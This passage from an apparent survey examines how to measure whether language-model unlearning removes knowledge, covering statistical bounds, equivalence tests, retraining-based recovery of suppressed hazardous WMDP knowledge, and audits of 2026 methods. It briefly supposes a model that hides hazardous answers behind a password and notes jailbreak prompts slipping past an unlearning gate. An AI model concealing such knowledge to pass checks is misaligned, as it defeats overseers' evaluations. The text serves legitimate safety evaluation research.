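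GUARD-IT's p-value was 0.77 on the smaller set, a clear pass, and 0.0014 on the larger one, a clear failure. The gap was 0.15 on the smaller set and 0.19 on the larger one. Even if the gap had stayed at 0.15, the larger set's 200 questions would have lowered the p-value to 0.02.

The failing score of 0.0014, from 200 questions, is arguably better evidence that the two models are close than the score of 0.77, from 40 questions. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far a sampled distribution is likely to differ from the true one. If the questions are independent, it gives a cautious 95% upper limit on the true gap between the two models' distributions of 0.40 with 200 questions and 0.62 with 40.

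Real changes in the model can outweigh the effect of sample size. With negative preference optimization, forget quality on the one-billion-parameter model rose from 0.003 to 0.14 because the gap narrowed from 0.40 to about 0.12. But the model's score on knowledge it was meant to keep was lower, at 0.45 instead of 0.59. A high p-value also doesn't mean that the model still works. One version of a method called GRUN reached 0.58 on the 40-question set, but a classifier rated almost all of the model's answers to those questions as gibberish.

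Forget quality can still rank methods on a single forget set, because a higher p-value always means a smaller gap when the set is the same. When comparing results across sets of different sizes, researchers should report the gap itself with an upper limit.

### An upper bound on remaining knowledge

The same approach works for accuracy. Instead of asking whether a score is significantly above chance, a researcher can calculate how much the model could still know. With four options and blind guessing, the one-sided 95% upper bound is approximately:

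share known ≤ (score − 0.25 + 1.645 × standard error) / 0.75

The standard error is √[score × (1 − score) / N]. A bound calculated this way falls below the true share only about 5% of the time. The table shows the bound for a score of exactly 25%, which would look like complete forgetting on any of these tests.

| Questions | A test of this size | Upper bound on answers known |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | smallest TOFU forget set | 15% |
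| 408 | WMDP chemistry | 4.7% |
| 1,273 | WMDP biology | 2.7% |
| 1,987 | WMDP cybersecurity | 2.1% |
| 3,668 | all of WMDP | 1.6% |

GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP cybersecurity from 43.1% to 26.5%, which is not significantly above the 25% expected from guessing (one-sided p ≈ 0.07). The best estimate is that the model still knows 2% of the answers, with an upper bound of 4.1%, or about 80 questions. Since it originally knew about 24% of the answers, up to a sixth of that knowledge could still be showing in its score. In the running example, RMU's score of 29.9% on biology gives an upper bound of about 9% of the answers.

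Written answers allow much tighter bounds, because a model rarely guesses one correctly. If none of N answers is right, the 95% upper bound is about 3/N. For 408 questions that is 0.7%, compared with 4.7% for a four-option test at chance. The formula above doesn't work here, because a score of zero gives a standard error of zero. For proportions near 0 or 1, *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* suggests Wilson intervals or an arcsine transformation.

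### Equivalence tests

Researchers can turn an upper bound on remaining knowledge into a test by deciding in advance how much they would accept. An equivalence test assumes that the model's accuracy differs from the target by at least a stated margin, and the model passes only if the data rule that out. With a small sample, the model will therefore usually fail, whereas a significance test would usually detect no difference.

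A one-sided test checks only whether the score is too high, and the model passes if the upper limit on its accuracy is below the target plus the margin. A two-sided test also requires the lower limit to be above the target minus the margin. The two-sided test is safer because a model that recognises right answers and avoids them can score below chance.

For a model that truly scores 25%, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing the one-sided test is approximately:

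N = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25 × 0.75 / margin²

The two-sided test replaces 0.84 with 1.28, because the model has to pass on both sides.

| Margin | Answers known at the margin | Questions, one-sided | Questions, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4.0% | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| 2 points | 2.7% | 2,900 | 4,000 |
| 1 point | 1.3% | 11,600 | 16,100 |

WMDP biology is just about large enough for the one-sided test with a 3-point margin, but even the full WMDP is too small for a 1-point margin. These figures assume that the model knows nothing. If it still knows 1% of the answers, showing that it is less than 3 points above chance takes about 2,300 questions instead of 1,300.

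A result can fail both kinds of test. GUARD-IT's cybersecurity score has a 90% interval from 24.8% to 28.1%, so it is neither significantly above chance nor shown to be within 3 points of it, and the result is inconclusive. Kaplan allows for this outcome in a method for measuring changes in a model's behaviour. The method fixes its equivalence bounds in advance and, when it detects no change, reports how large a change it could have missed.

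The target should be the effective floor, the score of a model that never learned the material, which isn't always 25% on four-option questions. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked such questions about invented people to three reference models that had never seen those people's details, and the models scored 11%, 14% and 13%. The same models scored 24–26% before any training on invented people, so learning about other people seems to have made them less likely to choose the right options. A two-sided test centred on 25% would have failed all three, although none had learned the details being tested.

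Comparing the unlearned model directly with a reference model solves this problem but takes more questions, because the reference also makes lucky guesses. If both models guess independently, the one-sided test with a 3-point margin needs about 2,600 questions. A claim about an unlearning method in general is even harder to support. For UNSIR, the image-unlearning method whose results varied so much between seeds, estimating average forget accuracy to within one point would take about 184 trained models, each with three unlearning runs, according to a calculation in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*.

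### Choosing the margin

Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results, since otherwise they could widen it until the model passes. They can't derive it from statistics, because it depends on how much harm the remaining knowledge could do.

A margin that sounds strict can be lenient for a model with a weak baseline. Scoring three points above chance corresponds to knowing 4% of the answers. That is about 8% of what Zephyr-7B originally knew on biology, but more than a third of what Phi-1.5 knew on cybersecurity, because Phi-1.5 started only 8.4 points above chance. Showing that no more than a tenth of the original knowledge remains takes about 750 questions for Zephyr-7B but about 16,400 for Phi-1.5, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the baseline's distance from chance. For a weak model, an absolute limit on remaining knowledge may be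 the only practical standard.

Which facts remain can also matter more than how many. The 2.7% bound on WMDP biology allows for about 34 known answers. These hardly matter if they concern which animals researchers used in a kidney study, but the model could still be dangerous if they include the one difficult step in making a virus more transmissible. Similarly, removing everyone else's address from the model doesn't protect a person whose address it still reveals.

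One remedy is to list the critical facts before unlearning and test each one many times. Suppose there are 30 facts and each has 20 four-option questions, all worded differently. A model that guesses independently on every question has about a 3% chance of getting 12 or more right on at least one of the facts. A model that answers correctly 80% of the time on a fact would reach 12 about 99% of the time. Each question needs new wrong options, or the model could repeat the same lucky choice on all 20. Asking for written answers instead of offering options avoids most of this problem.

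A developer might instead require the model to pass an equivalence test on every topic. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a single failure blocks the claim, but it makes passing harder. With five independent topics and 80% power on each, a model with no knowledge left would pass all five only a third of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,300 questions per topic instead of 1,300, with a 3-point margin.

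### The K-Bench protocol

K-Bench tests whether unlearning methods stop an AI agent, a model that can search documents and look up records, from revealing personal details. Its 5,000 invented people each have a date of birth, address, occupation and employer. The researchers place these details in the model's parameters, its prompt or a collection it can search. A query counts as a leak if the correct detail appears anywhere in the agent's visible output, including its reasoning, its search results and a summary it writes on request.

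Yu and colleagues chose their statistical tests before running the experiments. In the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, they ran 200 queries with each of three seeds, giving 600 pairs of results with and without the unlearning method. They used an exact McNemar test to compare the two results in each pair.

Testing many methods would make some useless ones look effective by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks all m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m. Results up to and including that rank count as significant. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results to about 5%. The researchers corrected the tests for forgetting separately from the tests for damage to other knowledge.

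According to their power analysis, 600 pairs would detect a 30% relative fall in leaks more than 95% of the time, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between the paired results. Power is lower when the original model leaks little. If it leaks on 10% of queries, power is about 92% with 600 pairs and only about 50% with 200, under the same assumptions. The benchmark's comparison of 20 published methods uses a single seed and 200 queries per model.

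The 600 pairs count as 600 separate questions only if the seeds use different queries. The pool of 3,200 suitable forget questions is large enough for that, and three independent draws of 200 would include about 563 different questions. If all three seeds used the same 200, the standard error could be up to 1.7 times the calculated value, because the agent always picks its most probable next token and would give nearly the same answers each time. A smaller K-Bench experiment on more realistic records must repeat a question in at least 111 of its 360 pairs, because it covers only 249 people and has one question about each. The repetition does not undermine that experiment's main result, because the most effective method cut leaks from 99.4% of queries to none.

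McNemar's test can show that leaks became less common, but not that they stopped. For its strongest verdict, K-Bench also requires a leak rate of 2% or less. This limit applies to the observed rate, so 12 leaks in 600 queries would meet it even though the upper bound on the true rate is 3.2%. Four leaks in 200 queries would also meet it, with an upper bound of about 4.5%. With no leaks, the upper bound would be 0.5% for 600 queries and 1.5% for 200.

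The rule for retained knowledge has the same weakness. The leak rate for people the model should remember must change by less than five points, but K-Bench again applies the limit to the observed change. If results changed on 10% of 200 queries, an equivalence test with the same margin would require the observed change in the leak rate to be below about 1.3 points.

K-Bench sensibly gives no score if the original agent leaks on fewer than 10% of queries. When the researchers put the details in Mistral-7B's prompt, the agent leaked on only 5% of queries, partly because it often refused to answer. One method reduced this to zero, which would have looked like perfect forgetting, but K-Bench gave no score because the original agent had leaked so little.

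### Knowledge outside the test

An upper bound applies only to questions like those on the test. WMDP excludes the most sensitive questions by design, and its remaining questions don't cover a random sample of all hazardous facts. A bound of 2.7% therefore gives little information about knowledge of a neighbouring topic that the test doesn't cover.

The upper bound also applies only to knowledge that the test brings out. Before any unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B's final answer gave away a personal detail stored in its parameters on 15% of K-Bench queries. When Yu and colleagues also read the summaries it wrote on request, the figure rose to 68%. An upper bound based on the final answers alone would have been about 18%, and more queries would have made it more precise but still misleading. Yu and colleagues describe even their own leak rates as lower bounds, because they used a fixed set of queries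 instead of adapting them to what the agent had already revealed.

GUARD-IT is the extreme case. Its cybersecurity score supports an upper bound of 4.1%, but anyone can restore the original model, which scores 43.1%, by removing the stored steering directions.

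## Does a real drop show that the knowledge is gone?

Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP biology fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, a drop of roughly 20 standard errors, while its MMLU score barely changed. Even a drop this clear doesn't establish whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal through a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model trained on web text would have slightly different parameters. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the parameters afterwards should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols:

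I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the base model's parameters, and U is the unlearning procedure. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. When I is zero, nobody could use the unlearned model's parameters to do better than guessing at the answer. A model that only suppresses the fact can score at chance while the mutual information stays high.

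Nobody can calculate how much of the knowledge remains in a real language model, so researchers try to bring it back and measure how much returns. Deeb and Roger accept that making knowledge hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety, but a developer who claims to have removed it is making a stronger claim.

### Bringing the score back

The Zephyr-7B figures come from Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared RMU with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely, and with ordinary safety training, which teaches it to refuse hazardous questions. They measured accuracy on WMDP biology under several interventions.

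| Test condition | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Further training on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Further training on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Part of the internal activations cancelled, no training | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Refusal training produced the largest drop of the three, 36.5 points, although it only teaches a model to decline to answer. A before-and-after test can't distinguish refusal training from unlearning.

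Feng and colleagues attribute the 62.4% to five retain-set examples, but Łucki and colleagues' table lists it under five forget-set examples. The difference matters because forget-set texts contain the kind of knowledge the test measures. The retain-set result is better evidence of suppression, because ten examples of general biology reversed 92% of RMU's drop even though they should contain few or none of the answers.

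Later experiments had broadly similar results. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, a Llama-3.1-8B model treated with RMU regained 27 points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, after a modest amount of further training. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few relevant examples fully restored the lost accuracy, but irrelevant examples did not.

### Can the test itself teach the model?

Feng and colleagues object that a recovery test can add knowledge as well as uncover it. Further training changes a model's parameters, so a higher score afterwards is evidence of surviving knowledge only if the same training would not raise the score of a model that lacked the knowledge.

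In one experiment, training Phi-1.5 on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors raised its accuracy on questions about others, although the model had no hidden knowledge of them to recover. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, a researcher would probably have wrongly concluded that unlearning had failed.

One likely cause of a score rising again is that the questions resemble one another. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on sentences with the same structure but different names can bring back forgotten answers. This training could restore access to old knowledge or teach the model what answers such questions usually have, and the higher score alone doesn't show which happened.

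Their next argument concerns prompts. Łucki and colleagues had used an optimised text of 100 tokens, placed before every question, to raise the RMU model's score to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues compared the amount of information in such a text with the amount in an answer key. Each token is one of about 32,000, which takes about 15 bits to specify, so the text can carry about 1,500 bits. Recording the right option out of four takes 2 bits, so a key to 55% of 1,300 questions takes about 1,430. In principle, the prompt could contain the answers. (A real key could be shorter, since guessing gets a quarter of the questions right anyway.)

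They also showed that an optimised prompt can raise the score of a model that has never undergone unlearning. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct until it had memorised the biology test, then used that copy to optimise a prompt. The prompt raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, and none of that rise can come from knowledge that unlearning had hidden.

The information count shows only that a prompt could hold the answers. Łucki and colleagues optimised their prompt on six questions, so the answers to the other 1,267 would have had to come from somewhere else. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the copy that had memorised the test could have supplied them. Alternatively, the prompt may have encouraged a shortcut such as picking the longest option, which scores 46% by itself.

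The objection is weaker for the model retrained on ten retain-set examples. Ten examples are far too few to teach hundreds of specialised facts, and better guessing probably wouldn't be enough to explain the rebound in its score either. Even Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, scored only 54.7% when it saw the options without the questions, while the retrained RMU model scored 61.6%. Most of the rebound therefore probably comes from knowledge that was still in the model.

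Feng and colleagues propose two principles for future tests. "Minimal information injection" means that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible, and they suggest that researchers set and publish a limit on the amount. "Downstream task awareness" means that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including written answers as well as multiple choice.

### Training on some facts and testing others

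Deeb and Roger designed their test to limit the problem of new information. They choose facts where knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and test it on the remaining fifth (157). If retraining makes the model willing to answer again, it should be able to answer questions about held-out facts that were only hidden, but not about those that were removed.

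To check that the facts were independent, the researchers ran the retraining on a model that had never learned one of their datasets, the birth years of people with randomly generated names. Its highest score was 31.2%, slightly above chance, but taking the best of several settings on so few questions could explain the difference.

They also checked that the test detects knowledge known to be present. They taught a model the birth years to 98% accuracy by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the layers that stored the information didn't change. Accuracy fell to 35%, which looks like a loss of 86% of the knowledge after correcting for guessing. After retraining on other birth years, accuracy on the held-out ones rose back to 83%.

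For knowledge from the original training, they report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the base model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was above 88% for every method Deeb and Roger tested on Llama 3 8B, when the method had done little damage to other knowledge. But this rate doesn't correct for lucky guesses, so it can be misleadingly high when the base model is weak. If the base model scores 40% after retraining, a model that knows nothing will score about 25% by guessing and have a recovery rate of 62.5%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers a recovery rate of 88% to 81% if the base model scored 70%, and to 68% if it scored 40%. Deeb and Roger looked for datasets on which the base model did well, which limits this error.

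For the birth years, which the model had learned in a separate final stage of training, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for two other methods. Even a model with no knowledge left would have a rate of at least 25%, so those two methods either removed most of the facts or hid them in a way that retraining didn't undo. A method's success on facts taught just before unlearning, as in TOFU, may therefore overstate how well it works on knowledge from the web.

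Some newer methods also withstand this kind of test. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers made a model forget five topics and then retrained it on two of them. On the other three, the model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 9 of 60 after 1,000.

A model can score low after retraining and still contain the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were hidden in a separate place in the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. A comment on Fabien Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a more extreme case, in which a model resists retraining but gives the hazardous answers to anyone who types a password. The recovery test would detect none of this knowledge, although all of it would still be in the model.

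### Giving a reference model the same training

The most direct answer to the objection about new information is to give the same further training to a reference model. Any improvement in that model must be fresh learning or better test-taking, so:

excess recovery = unlearned model's accuracy after further training − reference model's accuracy after the same training

Suppose both models start at 26%, and the training raises the unlearned model to 46% and the reference model to 40%. The unlearned model gains 20 points, but only 6 of them are evidence of surviving knowledge. A 6-point difference is about three standard errors with 1,273 questions but only about one with 157, so a small recovery test often can't separate the two explanations.

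Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this approach on TOFU in *Measure, Don't Optimize*. They retrain an unlearned model on some of the forgotten authors and measure the share of answers about the others that revive. They then subtract the share that revives in the reference model after identical training. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) makes a similar correction for image classifiers. On two of its datasets, many models recovered more than their references. A third dataset had more cases with no excess recovery, and in those cases the rebound could reflect how easy the images were to learn.

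The choice of training data also affects how much knowledge returns. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared unlearned models with a reference model and found that recovery was strongest when the training data included the forgotten examples themselves, and far weaker with indirect substitutes. With enough training, the knowledge returned with every method, so the useful measurement is how quickly it returns compared with the reference model.

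Comparing an unlearned model with a reference model can still mislead if researchers test only the phrasings they used during unlearning. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined unlearned models that seemed to match their references on those phrasings. On new paraphrases of 948 forgotten facts, the unlearned models' prediction error averaged 2.82 natural-log units below that of a model that had never learned the facts. The unlearned models therefore typically gave the right answers about 17 times the probability that the other model did.

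O'Brien and colleagues tested models that had never learned the knowledge because their training data had been filtered. They trained these models further on 305 million tokens from the WMDP biology forget set, for up to 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant to learning the knowledge throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps.

The experiment with harmless text gives even stronger evidence of suppression. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The articles overlap very little with the test questions, so most of the rebound after circuit breaking came from knowledge the model already had.

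One result from O'Brien and colleagues supports Feng and colleagues, however. An optimised change to the filtered models' internal activations raised their multiple-choice scores, but it had little effect when the models couldn't see the other options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the change taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The filtered models also answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a test that supplies relevant text may measure reading rather than memory.

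Excess recovery doesn't necessarily mean that the facts survived. A reader of Roger's post imagined cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model and leaving a hole of exactly the right shape, so that a little training on the books might restore the rest. Roger replied that a hole that is easy to fill gives little security, because somebody trying to misuse the model could fill it too. This is a good reason for a safety developer to count such recovery as failure, even if the model no longer contained a usable copy of the facts.

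### Changing the question

Recovery also depends on how the evaluator scores the answers. Feng and colleagues found that retrained models' accuracy on WMDP biology tended to return to the base model's level when the most probable letter counted as the answer. Accuracy on the same questions tended to stay lower when they scored by the probability of each option's full text, especially for models unlearned with NPO.

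The results differed more sharply between answer formats on a measure of memorisation that involves searching for the shortest added text that makes a model give the right answer. When the model only had to choose a letter from A to D, both RMU and NPO reduced the success rate slightly. When the right letter had to be the most probable of all possible tokens, both reduced it a great deal. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the success rate but NPO raised it above the base model's. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about NPO by changing the format.

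Changing the instruction can also raise an unlearned model's score substantially. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, tested a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer's wording it contained. The base model scored 0.973 and the unlearned model 0.568, but instructing the unlearned model to act as a completely obedient assistant raised its score to 0.779.

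This test had only 35 questions, and Chen and colleagues had dropped any that both models got right or both got wrong, so some of the rise may be regression to the mean. Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. On another benchmark, Phi-3 scored 0.629 before unlearning and at least 0.695 after every method, perhaps because its answers became longer.

In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) ask about a person without naming them. A question might describe someone through the Hyperloop transport concept and ask which of several other facts fits the same person. The correct choice is the one about Neuralink, so the model has to connect two facts about Elon Musk. Maharjan and Liu trained Qwen3-8B to forget Musk and kept only the indirect questions that the base model had answered correctly by identifying him.

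| Method | Overlap with correct answers, direct questions | Accuracy, indirect questions about Musk | Accuracy, indirect questions on retained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.311 | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.272 | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| GradDiff variant | 0.282 | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| NPO variant | 0.112 | 64.9% | 75.8% |

NPO shows the contrast most clearly, because it cut direct recall by almost two-thirds while the model still answered 64.9% of the indirect questions. The other two methods hardly changed the overlap score, although they made the correct answers to the direct questions much less probable. After each of the three methods, Qwen named Musk about nine times out of ten in the reasoning it wrote before answering the indirect questions.

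The raw drops are hard to interpret because the 100% baselines result from how the questions were selected. Subtracting the drop on retained people leaves a targeted drop of 18 points for gradient ascent, 5 for GradDiff and 11 for NPO, which suggests that much of the lost accuracy came from general damage to the model. It is still unclear how many of the questions a model could answer if it knew about the companies but had never read about Musk.

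For little-known people, the NPO model never named the person in its reasoning but still answered 60% to 90% of the selected questions correctly. Maharjan and Liu conclude that the model linked the two facts directly. Because the questions are multiple-choice, lucky guesses and general associations could explain part of that score.

### Predicting recovery from inside the model

Retraining every unlearned model is expensive, so Song and colleagues looked for a way to predict recovery from a model's internal activations. They ask questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name, and keep the cases where the model doesn't produce it. They then translate activations from the middle and later layers into words and check whether the author's name is among the ten strongest candidates. Their score, J-Access, places the result on a scale from the reference model (0) to the original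 model (1):

J-Access = (unlearned − reference) / (original − reference)

They applied it to 398 unlearned models produced by eight methods. In 85% of them, the name was more accessible than in the reference model, and in 73% it was significantly more accessible. The median score was 0.69, so the typical model had moved less than a third of the way towards the reference, even though it didn't give the name in its answers.

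On a subset of these models, J-Access predicted recovery moderately well. Its correlation with excess revival was 0.35, and its correlation with the number of training steps needed for recovery was −0.70, so models with higher scores tended to recover faster. But the correlation with excess revival was only 0.18 among models that had passed a loose test of forgetting, the ones a developer would most want to check.

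J-Access couldn't predict which facts would return. Song and colleagues measured the probability that a fact that returned had a higher score than one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. J-Access reached 0.504, and the best alternative, the answer's probability before retraining, reached 0.582. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, so reopening it restores some of them almost unpredictably. Whether a single answer returns is also noisy, which limits how well any measure could predict it.

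Other internal measures show similar promise for whole models. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found strong positive correlations between its estimate of residual knowledge and the success of recovery attempts. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found a correlation of 0.65 between internal change and recovered accuracy, but with only 11 models, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.9. The paper also found that some models seemed to resist recovery only because unlearning had broken them, so a recovery test also needs to check general ability.

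Such a measure can stop working once developers train against it. Song and colleagues added a penalty for high J-Access to the unlearning procedure, which made the remaining knowledge harder for the measure to detect. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that revived rose from 28% to 39%.

Some unlearned models resisted recovery. Song and colleagues used a separate measure, based on swapping activations between models, to identify runs in which unlearning was deep or shallow. After retraining, no answers returned in the deep RMU runs, compared with 70% in the shallow ones. For GradDiff, the figures were 2.5% and 80%. The same method can therefore nearly remove the knowledge in one run and only suppress it in another.

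## How do published removal results fare when checked this way?

Four results from 2026 show how much a reader can establish from published figures alone. Each check tests four claims, from weakest to strongest: the score fell, the fall was specific to the target, little of the knowledge remains, and the knowledge is gone.

The papers report averages but not the model's answer to each question, so the 95% intervals for drops in accuracy treat the before and after scores as independent. This usually makes the intervals too wide, so a drop that passes would probably also pass if the answers to each question were available.

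### GUARD-IT on Zephyr-7B

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* tests GUARD-IT, a method that steers a model's activations without changing its parameters. GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy went from 58.90% to 58.05%.

The 16.6-point drop has an interval of 13.7 to 19.5, so luck can't explain it. After correction for guessing, knowledge fell from about 24% of the answers to 2%.

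Subtracting the MMLU loss of 0.85 points leaves a targeted drop of 15.8 points, so general damage can't explain the result either. But the paper gives only the overall MMLU score, which could hide damage close to the target. The same loss would result if the model fell from its average accuracy to guessing on about 350 of the 14,042 MMLU questions. Those could include most of the computer security section, where RMU did much of its damage. Hu and colleagues also estimate that the forget set covers only 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions, so the target is a subject rather than a set of documents.

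The upper bound on remaining knowledge, 4.1% of the answers, assumes that the researchers fixed their settings before seeing the test scores. They chose the layer and the steering strength with a sweep that runs one evaluation per combination, and they don't mention using separate questions for it, so it is safest to assume they used the test questions. If ten settings were equally good and the model guessed independently under each, the lowest of the ten scores would, by chance, be about 1.5 points below the true score. The true score would then be about 28%, and remaining knowledge would be 4%, with an upper bound of 6%.

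Still, 28% might be the lowest score a well-targeted method should produce. In Easley and Farquhar's sample, 20 of 128 cybersecurity questions were harmless. If Zephyr-7B kept its usual accuracy on those and guessed on the rest, it would score about 28%.

The average also doesn't show where the remaining knowledge is. GUARD-IT uses a gate to decide which questions to steer, and the unmodified model answers the rest. If the gate missed about 8% of the questions and steering reduced the model to guessing on the others, the score would be about 26.5%, which matches the reported figure. In the paper's TOFU experiments, the gate caught 86% of the forget questions, and 74% when the researchers wrapped them in jailbreak prompts (text designed to get around safeguards). If the gate caught only 74% of the WMDP questions, the score would be about 30%.

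The strongest claim fails by the paper's own account, because the content stays in the parameters.

The paper also claims to improve on RMU, which scored 28.20% on cybersecurity and 57.50% on MMLU. The RMU figures come from Li and colleagues, so a paired comparison isn't possible. An unpaired test gives p-values of about 0.22 for cybersecurity and 0.35 for MMLU, so neither improvement is statistically significant.

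### Null-space projection on Phi-1.5

Wang and colleagues insert adapters, which are small extra matrices, into a model's middle layers. To try to preserve ordinary knowledge, they restrict each adapter's changes to the approximate null space, the directions that the model's activations on retain text hardly use. On Phi-1.5, the method lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 33.37% to 28.33% and MMLU accuracy from 43.90% to 41.60%.

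The cybersecurity score dropped by 5.0 points, with an interval of 2.2 to 7.9. This drop would be significant even in the least favourable case, where the base model had got wrong every question that the unlearned model got right. Knowledge corrected for guessing fell from about 11% to 4%.

Whether the drop was targeted depends on how general damage affects scores. If damage lowers every score by the same number of points, subtracting the 2.3-point MMLU loss leaves a targeted drop of 2.7 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 5.8, which includes zero. That interval assumes the full MMLU exam was used. The researchers describe focusing on topics close to the target, and the interval would be wider with fewer questions. If damage removes the same share of above-chance accuracy on every test, the MMLU result implies a cybersecurity loss of 1.0 point, and the observed loss is significantly larger.

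Neither version explains why GradDiff raised the same model's cybersecurity score by 6.6 points while lowering its MMLU score by 4.8. That rise is larger than the 5.0-point drop under examination. Only a sham run, with the adapters trained to remove something unrelated, could show whether the drop also comes from a change in how the model picks answers.

Little knowledge remains in absolute terms, since the model appears to retain at most 7% of the answers. But it never had many more than that, and the method removed an estimated 60% of its above-chance accuracy, with an interval from 31% to 84%.

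Phi-1.5 started from a higher score on biology, but its result is harder to interpret. Its accuracy fell from 53.26% to 40.46%, clearly more than noise. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct on 42% of these questions (O'Brien and colleagues put it at 46%). If Phi-1.5 guesses at random when it doesn't know an answer, the share of answers it knew fell from 38% to 21%, but if it instead picks the longest option and is right 42% of the time, that share fell from 19% to zero. Its score when shown only the answer options would help determine which estimate is closer.

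Correct answers in every option order don't prove that a model knows the material. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* also tested a small model, gemma-2b-it, which answered 172 biology questions correctly in all 24 possible orders. When the prompt left out the question, the model still got 39 of the 172 right in every order.

The knowledge isn't gone from Phi-1.5. The original parameters stay frozen, and removing the adapters restores the original computation.

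### Fifty open questions about scientific claims

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models*, tried to make models forget claims from published papers, as a developer might want after a retraction. Most of their tests use structured formats such as multiple choice and true or false. To see whether forgetting extends beyond these formats, they wrote 50 open-ended questions about 50 computer science claims and applied GradDiff (also called gradient difference) to the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

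The reported score measures how improbable the correct answers are under the model, so there is no accuracy to correct for guessing. The average negative log-likelihood rose from 1.39 to 2.59. If this is an average per token, the typical token of a correct answer became about 3.3 times less probable.

The paper doesn't report how much these 50 changes varied. The average rise of 1.20 would be statistically significant unless their standard deviation exceeded about 4.2, and a standard deviation that large is unlikely. The median also rose by 0.82, from 1.37 to 2.19. Even if 49 answers had changed by 0.82 and one extreme change accounted for the rest of the average rise, the standard deviation would be only 2.7. The shift is therefore probably real despite the small sample.

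It isn't clear that the shift was targeted, because the researchers report no results on open-ended questions about other knowledge. A model that had become worse at writing about computer science in general would also assign lower probability to the correct answers. Their structured tests make such a general decline a serious possibility. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers before and after one gradient difference run on OLMo.

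| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Used for unlearning | 94.2% | 58.2% |
| Same claims, different questions | 89.2% | 88.2% |
| Other facts from the same papers | 83.5% | 72.0% |
| Claims from papers they cite | 90.8% | 84.2% |

The model could still answer new questions about the claims it was supposed to forget, and it got worse at facts that should have been kept. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress surface patterns, though they call the result on open questions preliminary.

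Regression to the mean can't explain much of the 36-point drop in the first row. The researchers had used OLMo's own answers to screen the questions, which could inflate the baseline, but scores on the screened questions left out of unlearning fell by only a point (second row).

Scores can also rise after unlearning for no obvious reason. When the researchers used a version of NPO to make a Llama model unlearn one set of questions, its accuracy on the other set about the same claims rose from 77.6% to 86.4%.

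Another check in the same paper is smaller than it looks. The researchers put the options of ten multiple-choice questions in all 24 orders, and accuracy on the resulting 240 variants fell from 94.6% to 47.5%. Treating the variants as separate questions gives an interval of about 40 to 54 percentage points for the drop. But if the model keeps or loses all 24 variants of a question together, there are only ten independent results, and the interval widens to about 9 to 85 points.

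The 50 questions can't be used to measure how much knowledge remains, because nobody has measured the probability a model would assign to these answers if it hadn't been trained on the papers. The researchers could get a rough baseline by testing OLMo with open questions about the 2025 papers they have already sampled, which aren't in its training data.

### A simulated student

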